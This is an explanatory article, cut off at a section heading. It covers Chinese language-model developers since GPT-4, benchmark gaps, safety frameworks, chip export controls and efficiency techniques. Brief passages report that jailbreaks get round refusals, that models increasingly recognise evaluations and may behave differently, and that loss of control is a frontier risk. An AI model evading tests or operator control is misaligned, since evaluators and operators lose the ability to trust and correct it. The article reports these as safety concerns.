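# Large language models in China since GPT-4: catching up, safety frameworks and competitive pressure

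## GPT-4, the Chinese developers and the two meanings of safety

A large language model is a neural network that a developer trains on text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to answer, reason and act. Chinese internet companies, start-ups and state-backed laboratories have built many such models since 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, which they then tried to match. Many of these developers release open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify a model's trained parameters. The Chinese government reviews chatbots before they open to the public, mainly for the content of their answers. Analysts disagree about how much attention the developers pay to rarer and more severe dangers, such as models helping people make biological weapons, and about how far competition explains that level of attention.

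### GPT-4 as a yardstick

Newer models surpassed GPT-4 long ago. By late 2026 the best open Chinese models trailed the best public American ones by months, and both were far more capable than anything available in 2023. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that July, third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

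GPT-4, launched on 14 March 2023, still marks the start of the race. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described it that day as the latest move in a heated competition among technology powers. The model took in text and images and produced text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave its results on exams written for people. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, compared with about the 10th for GPT-3.5, the previous model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best rival system.

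The bar exam figure overstated GPT-4's performance. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups and placed it at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th of qualified attorneys. GPT-4 also solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems in OpenAI's tests. But it did lead other language models, and its scores were public, so anyone could compare a new model against them.

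OpenAI published GPT-4's scores but withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. It did describe how it had forecast GPT-4's final loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text. Its engineers fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to much smaller models, where L is loss, C is compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve predicted the loss accurately from models that had used a small fraction of GPT-4's compute. For a rival, this implied that a good part of GPT-4's advantage came from compute, which money could buy.

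Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that the United States restricted exports of the most powerful training chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, five years after the government's national plan for AI. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

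The GPT-4 report also set an example in disclosure. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits OpenAI with a style of reporting that presented test results, safety information and admitted limitations together, and that influenced the wider industry. But the GPT-4 report also made it respectable to keep technical details secret.

### How a language model is made, and where safety work enters

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages. For a language model, these stages reduce to three main steps: pretraining (with the data collection before it), post-training and deployment.

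Pretraining starts with text from across the internet, which the developer cleans and filters. The model then works through billions or trillions of examples. Each time it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the network's "weights", the strengths of its internal connections, which the developer may later release. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but little training in how to behave towards a user. Safety work at this step consists mostly of removing dangerous material from the data so that the model is less likely to learn it. Filters make mistakes, though, and are hard to apply to so much text.

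Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developer shows it examples of good answers, rewards answers that human raters prefer, and, for mathematics and code, rewards answers that a computer can check. The developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to resist "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get round a refusal. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts.

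OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training had changed the model's behaviour far more than its knowledge, which suggests that a model trained to refuse a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. A dangerous-capability evaluation is therefore needed to test how far a model could help cause severe harm, separately from whether it refuses to. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that gains in ability now come increasingly from post-training, so testing only the base model would miss some of what the finished model can do.

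In deployment, the developer puts the model into a product with a chat window, web search and other tools. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and close those that misuse the model. It can also release the model in stages to larger and larger groups of users, with checks between stages. These safeguards depend on the developer running the service, since someone who downloads open weights can run the model without the filters.

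### The developers and the research institutes

China's best-known language models come from four internet companies and five start-ups, though others, such as Huawei, also train models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, lists Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun among the "AI tigers", a label that Chinese media and investors gave to a group of promising start-ups. The internet companies and start-ups have financial ties. Alibaba, for example, competes with Moonshot but is also one of its lead investors.

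Most of the nine now release at least some open weights. ByteDance keeps its flagship models closed, and *China's AI Surge 2026* (International Business Times, 2026) contrasts this with its rivals' more open strategy. The details below come largely from two industry surveys by the news agency AFP, *China's top AI players* (The Star, April 2026) and *Os principais atores da IA na China* (GZH, July 2026).

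| Developer | Main models | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud company whose open models programmers around the world adapt |
| ByteDance | Doubao, Seed | Owner of TikTok; its Doubao chatbot had more than 300 million monthly users by July 2026, according to GZH |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Operator of the messaging app WeChat; a cautious entrant that has since raised its spending |
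| Baidu | Ernie | Search company that launched one of China's first chatbots and, as Stanford HAI notes, later opened the weights of some flagship models |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4, R1 | Began in 2023 as a hedge fund's side project; its cheap R1 model startled investors worldwide in January 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Beijing start-up behind Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Z.ai | GLM | Tsinghua University spin-off, formerly called Zhipu; a major supplier of chatbot tools to Chinese businesses |
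| MiniMax | MiniMax | Consumer-oriented start-up with products from AI companions to video generators |
| StepFun | Step | Shanghai start-up that works on models for images and sound as well as text, increasingly for use on devices |

Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory matter as much to the safety debate as the companies do. Sheehan (2024) found in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that much of the country's technical safety research came from groups at leading universities, and relatively little from the leading AI companies. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, has warned publicly of extreme risks from AI, and his students have founded leading start-ups. The Beijing Academy held a full-day forum on the safety of advanced models for Chinese and Western scientists in June 2023. The state-affiliated Shanghai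 AI Laboratory is among China's most prolific producers of technical safety research.

### One word, two subjects

Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Sheehan warns that this blurs catastrophic risk with other concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to the policing of political content. Some translators write "safety/security" when they cannot tell which a Chinese author meant.

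Context sometimes shows which meaning of *anquan* is intended. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appeared near passages on food and drug safety and on biosecurity, while AI-generated content was covered in a separate section, and Sheehan concluded that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But an official explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs and privacy and did not explicitly mention catastrophic risks from advanced models.

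*Anquan* can cover both content security and frontier risks. Content security means keeping illegal, politically forbidden or socially harmful output out of a public service. Frontier risks are severe harms from the most capable models: help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

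China's binding AI rules focus mainly on content security. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) identify control of politically sensitive content as the main motive for these rules so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese standard for generative AI and counts more than 30 named risks in it. Some, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, are familiar outside China too, while others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history.

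Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, tested one such question in July 2025. He asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Such efforts are listed under "undermining national unity" in sample test questions marketed as a supplement to China's content standard. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 replied with stock statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures and named no programme. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. A single question can't measure how common such responses are, but it illustrates the kind of behaviour that content security rewards.

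One frontier risk is that extremists and terrorists might use AI systems to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document from September 2025, warns of this risk and proposes keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of training data.

A model can be safe in one sense and not the other. One that gives the approved reply to every political question in a regulator's test bank would pass a review of political content, but it would still be dangerous if it helped a novice past the obstacles to making a pathogen because the request looked like ordinary laboratory work. A model that discusses Taiwan's democratisation freely but knows almost nothing about weapons would fail the review, yet pose little risk of mass harm. A model can pass a content test with stock replies, but a dangerous-capability evaluation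 has to establish what it could do for a determined attacker who gets past them. Loss of control need not involve a forbidden subject. The answers about Uyghur culture are therefore no evidence, either way, of how much GLM-4.5 or R1 could help someone build a weapon.

Developers filter data, train refusals and probe models with hostile questions both for content security and to reduce frontier risks, so a company with a large content-security operation already has some of the tools it would need for frontier risks. It is hard to tell from a company's promises whether it uses them that way, because the two purposes share a vocabulary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of commitments on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought they strongly resembled Western thinking about safeguards against catastrophe. Colville objected that ten of the signatories had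 also contributed to the content standards, and inferred that political security came first in their understanding of the word. Both readings could be right. A document that names the specific harm, as Framework 2.0 does with weapons and loss of control, is better evidence of concern about frontier risks than repeated references to *anquan*.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests for, which results it considers too dangerous, and how it responds to them. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of published frameworks, covers twelve companies and shows how these parts fit together.

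The developer first chooses its risk domains, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies add manipulation or loss of control. The developer then sets thresholds within each domain. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Its "Critical" threshold includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

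Tests show how close a model has come. They have to draw out its full ability, because a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look safe. Only seven of the twelve frameworks address this. Bengio and colleagues add a newer problem, which is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

The responses are "if-then commitments". If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. If the model reaches Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development. Most frameworks also include measures to protect the weights from theft. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

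Finally, NVIDIA's framework assigns decisions according to risk level. At the fourth of its five levels, the head of a business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment; at the fifth, an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, decides. Who decides matters because thresholds leave room for judgement. Bengio and colleagues point out that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on acceptable risk, and that no standardised external audits exist. Developers with a launch date to meet therefore largely judge their own results.

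Most of this began as voluntary practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, listed Z.ai among them under its earlier name. California has since made the practice mandatory for the largest developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, they must publish a framework every year that covers catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. None of the twelve companies in METR's December 2025 comparison was Chinese.

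## How far behind Chinese models were, and are

When GPT-4 appeared, Chinese researchers had been building large language models for several years, but on one widely used test their best-known open model had been about two years behind OpenAI. The gap has since shrunk to between about three and seven months, according to estimates for late 2026. The estimates differ mostly because they are based on different tests.

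### University models before GPT-4

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The comparison made Wu Dao look too strong, because its size was a poor guide to its ability. It was a "mixture of experts", a network divided into parts, only a few of which work on any given piece of text.

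GLM-130B, which a Tsinghua University laboratory and the start-up Z.ai released in August 2022, allowed a more direct comparison. It had 130 billion parameters, handled English and Chinese, and came with open weights. In its developers' own tests it answered 44.8% of the MMLU exam questions correctly, about one percentage point more than GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May 2020, 27 months earlier. GPT-4, which came out seven months after GLM-130B, scored 86.4%.

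The people behind these models went on to run companies. Tsinghua researchers founded Z.ai in 2019, and its first GLM model came out in March 2021, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jie Tang, the Tsinghua professor who led the Wu Dao project, was among the founders. The GLM method, which trains a network to fill in blanked-out stretches of text piece by piece, came from a 2021 Tsinghua paper. Zhilin Yang, who co-wrote that paper with Tang, founded Moonshot in 2023. Tsinghua also stayed involved in developing GLM models, and the research group Epoch AI lists it as co-developer of GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, both from 2025. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a hedge fund.

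### The rush of 2023

Baidu was the first big Chinese company to present a rival to ChatGPT. It unveiled its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release. It showed recorded demonstrations instead of live ones, and its shares fell that day. Alibaba presented Qwen in April. So many companies followed that the Chinese press wrote of a "war of a hundred models". Most of the public could not use the chatbots until regulators allowed their public release in late August.

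Meta's Llama made it much easier for Chinese developers to build their own models. Some adapted Meta's weights by training them further on Chinese text. Others used only the design of the network and did a full, expensive training run to produce their own weights, as the start-up 01.AI did for Yi-34B, released that November.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so that models from different years can be compared. The table gives selected scores as they stood at the end of 2025.

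| Release | Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | United States | 125.8 |
| September 2023 | Qwen-14B | China | 111.8 |
| November 2023 | Yi-34B | China | 117.3 |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | China | 125.3 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | United States | 135.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | United States | 142.3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 139.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | United States | 146.8 |
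| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | China | 145.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 154.0 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 144.6 |

Yi-34B was about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 116.6, and well short of GPT-4. The early scores have margins of error that span ten points or more, so small differences between them mean little.

### Claims of parity with GPT-4

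In late 2023, Chinese companies began to say that they had caught up. When Baidu launched ERNIE 4.0 that October, its chief executive, Robin Li, said it was in no way inferior to GPT-4, and supported this mainly with demonstrations on stage. Two months later, ERNIE 4.0 scored 79 on SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language benchmark run independently of Baidu. That was the highest score of any Chinese model, but GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's updated version of GPT-4, scored about 91.

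Z.ai made a more modest claim for GLM-4 in January 2024. By its own measurements, the model scored 81.5% on MMLU, about 94% of GPT-4's result, and came closer to GPT-4 on some other tests. In May 2024 Alibaba reported that its latest Qwen model had matched GPT-4 Turbo on OpenCompass, a set of tests run by an outside group, Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Epoch AI also dates the first Chinese model above GPT-4 to May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's launch. That makes Baidu's claim premature by about seven months. Epoch can rank only models for which it has enough test results, so a closed model that few outsiders tested might have passed GPT-4 somewhat sooner. The SuperCLUE scores don't suggest that ERNIE 4.0 did. By the time a Chinese model passed the original GPT-4, OpenAI had released GPT-4o.

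### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis found it nearly level with GPT-4o, then seven months old, at 94.1 against 95.5, but scores so near the top of a scale can hide a real difference. The tracker in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's broader index and matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. That puts V3 9.8 months behind, the widest gap the tracker has recorded.

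R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI had shown its first such model, o1-preview, the previous September. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* describes R1 as the start of a revival in open models among Chinese companies. Until then the most prominent open models had been the Llama models from Meta, an American company, so older estimates of how far "open models" trailed are largely about Llama.

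After R1, Chinese models improved more slowly than the excitement about it suggested. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released a leading model between July and December 2025, and all three scored within about a point of 145 on Epoch's index. Over the same months, the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

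### The models of 2026

Progress resumed in 2026. In a later edition of the index, which slightly revised the scores, Epoch AI put Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 148.2 in January, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 at 149.9 in early April and Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 on 20 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, three days later. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out the same week. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points and Kimi K2.6 54, against 60 for GPT-5.5.

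Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model had impressed Silicon Valley by matching models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools. After testing GLM-5.2 in July, CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but no better overall than GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

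Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, ranked K3 third on its index. Interconnects estimated that K3 had narrowed the gap, previously put at a disputed six to nine months, to perhaps three to five. It also considered K3 a different kind of achievement from R1, because DeepSeek had quickly adopted a new type of model, while Moonshot had done well at the known work of scaling up data, algorithms and training tasks.

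In August Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3, which it first opened only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a vulnerability into a working attack. Such comparisons can understate the ability of American models, because their filters can block tasks and a refused task counts as a failed one. CAISI switches the filters off when it measures cyber ability, but a competitor testing the public versions normally can't.

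By November Moonshot had also released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December.

### Turning a score into months

Analysts express the gap as a length of time by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score and counting the time between the two releases. CAISI, for example, placed GLM-5.2 at the same overall level as the American model GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a gap of 187 days, or about six months.

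Usually the scores don't match so closely. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, above o1-preview (135.3, released on 12 September 2024) and below o1 (142.3, released on 17 December). The gap is 130 days, or 4.3 months, if measured from o1-preview, which R1 outscored, and 34 days if measured from o1, the first American model with a higher score. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, pairs R1 with o1-preview. American developers passed R1's level sometime between the two releases, but the data don't show when.

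The measured lag also depends on which day the analyst picks. It is shortest when a Chinese model comes out and can then grow until the next one. Epoch AI calculates the gap between the two countries for every day since 2023 and gets an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Analysts who look only at release days will tend to report a lag nearer the minimum.

A gap in index points does not convert reliably into months. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of eight points between open and closed models in early 2026 would equal nearly seven months, but Epoch's direct comparison of dates gave four months. The best score rises in jumps, so a model can be many points behind the leader even if it came out only a few months after the release it matches.

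### Why the current estimates differ

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest of the recent estimates, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months as of October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Both estimates are for open models, but Epoch finds that the gap for Chinese models is very similar, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

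These two figures can both be right, because Raschka used Artificial Analysis's general index and Epoch used an index of cyber tests alone. They also measured different Chinese models. GLM-5.2 allows a cleaner comparison because several people measured it.

| Who compared | Test | American model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026) and the later Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
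| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | All its capability tests | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 6.1 months |

So the choice of test alone can triple the gap. The developer's own figure is the smallest, as one might expect.

One reason is that developers train with well-known benchmarks in mind. The questions are public, so they can end up in the training data, and even a developer who keeps them out can train on similar tasks. American companies have the same incentive, but *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open models more than closed ones. CAISI found a similar pattern with PortBench, an unpublished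 test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on it, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were level at about 91, though part of that contrast comes from GPQA having become too easy to separate strong models.

Tests that resemble real use also leave the size of the gap uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. That estimate applies to models running on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on a single server scored about ten points below the leader on the index Mozilla used. Votes by users point to a longer lag. IT之家's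 *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as the highest Chinese model in the November ranking from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers. It was in 22nd place, behind Claude Opus 4.6, which was then nine months old. But the same voters rated Opus 4.6 level with Anthropic's far more capable Fable 5.2, so these votes are a weak guide to what the best models can do.

Unreleased American models make the real gap between the laboratories larger than any of these numbers. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only to selected organisations, scored 57.2 on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5, the best public model CAISI listed, scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Chinese companies may hold back models too, but outsiders know little about them. The public comparison is the relevant one for judging what an attacker can download, but it leaves out some of the strongest American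 work, which matters for judging which country's laboratories are ahead.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is still closing. On yaroslavvb's tracker, it fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found the gap narrowing in cybersecurity, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap between open and closed models was slightly smaller in October 2025, at three months, than in early 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around R1, in January 2025. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that commentators kept describing China as catching up through a year in which evaluations consistently showed its models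 behind. People can easily mistake a steady lag of a few months for a shrinking one because Chinese models keep getting much better.

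## How Chinese models are built with fewer chips

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders with far less computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American export controls cause much of the shortage. Chinese developers make up for part of it by designing models that need less computation and by renting chips abroad. The US government also accuses them of copying from American models.

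### The export controls

The controls of October 2022 capped the performance of the chips that Nvidia and other American companies could sell to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The H800 calculates as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, tightened them to stop H800 sales too, and Nvidia switched to the slower H20. From that November, exporters also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country.

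US policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20, which froze large Chinese orders. By July, after its chief executive lobbied President Trump, Nvidia expected to get the licences (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of the more powerful H200 to China and began to judge them case by case, under strict conditions (Baker McKenzie, 2026, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

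Chinese companies could also get computing power outside China. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on chip exports worldwide, and exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) described concern that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Blackwell chips, a newer and faster Nvidia generation. BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement had always covered such subsidiaries, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

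The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting out computing time on chips that stayed in a third country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to rent computing time to Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules.

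A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this trade. It requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

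BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deals contestable, and data centres could cite the bureau's old advice as an obvious defence. The practical effect is not yet visible.

### The chips in use

Chinese developers have trained mostly on Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% had been trained on Western hardware. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, could do about a third as many calculations per second as Nvidia's B200. Huawei's software was also newer and crashed more often. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, reportedly discarded more than half of its advanced chips, compared with about a tenth at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's.

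Job advertisements provide more recent evidence. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found that ByteDance was recruiting engineers to speed up its models on Nvidia chips, and that another ByteDance post gave preference to people who knew Huawei's chips. Their best guess was that companies often used Chinese chips to run finished models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Z.ai did train an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, but the model has only 16 billion parameters. Advertisements list the skills a company wants, so they can't be used to work out how many chips it has.

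Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. Huawei was able to provide only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported his remarks and also quoted the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, who believed Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. BIS was still investigating at the time.

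China's national total can hide how few chips each company has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. It argued that China could still match the largest American training runs by concentrating its chips in one place. Liang's remarks suggest that this had not happened at DeepSeek, one of the most obvious candidates. Companies also need chips to serve customers, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after K3's launch because it ran out of capacity. A company this short of chips has to ration them among training, serving customers and all its other work, including safety tests.

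### Running only part of the network

The largest saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which Wu Dao 2.0 already used in 2021. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router. The router scores the experts for each token (a word or part of a word), and only the few with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

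DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, about 3%, according to DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters by selecting 16 of 896 experts, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The amount of calculation depends mainly on the active parameters, while the inactive ones still let the network store more knowledge.

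The inactive experts must still be held in memory. Developers spread them over many chips, so tokens must constantly move between chips, and the H800 was weak at this. In V4, DeepSeek's engineers split the experts into groups, and the chips calculate for one group while data for the next is on its way, so they spend less time waiting. In general use, this made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with strong conventional software. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

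Routers also tend to send more work to some experts and leave others idle. For V3, DeepSeek added a small positive or negative bias to each expert's score and adjusted it in fixed steps as the load changed. For K3, Moonshot calculates the adjustment needed directly from the distribution of the router's scores, so the balancing responds faster.

### Shrinking the attention memory

A language model chooses the next token using "attention", which compares the current token with the earlier ones. The model stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, a key to compare against and a value to read from, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token and becomes a serious burden on memory when a model works for hours on a program or reads hundreds of documents.

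DeepSeek V4 compresses the cache along the length of the text. In some layers the model

1. merges each short run of neighbouring tokens into a single entry;
2. scores the merged entries with a small, cheap network to find those most relevant to the current token;
3. applies full attention only to the best-scoring entries, plus the most recent tokens, which it keeps uncompressed.

Other layers merge much longer runs of tokens and attend to all of the resulting entries. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache.

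DeepSeek went further in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which several layers share one cache. The main part of this cache takes up 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit into less than a gigabyte. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much, so a million tokens would have filled the memory of almost five H100s. The new model also uses only 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

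In Moonshot's K3, three-quarters of the attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a cache that grows with it. The summary loses detail, so every fourth layer uses ordinary attention over the whole text.

### Arithmetic with fewer bits

Chips can multiply numbers faster when each is stored in fewer bits, and those numbers also take up less memory. Developers commonly trained models with 16 bits per number. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the heavy calculations in training V3, and kept more precision where rounding errors were most harmful.

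Models now commonly store each of their experts' weights in 4 bits. In K3, Moonshot combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit numbers for the intermediate results, a format it says it chose to suit many kinds of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3* (2026). K3's weights would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and roughly a quarter of that at 4 bits. Rounding the weights this coarsely after training would harm the model, so Moonshot simulates the rounding during post-training and the model adapts to it. For now, the format mainly saves memory, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers, according to DeepSeek.

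### Learning from answers a computer can check

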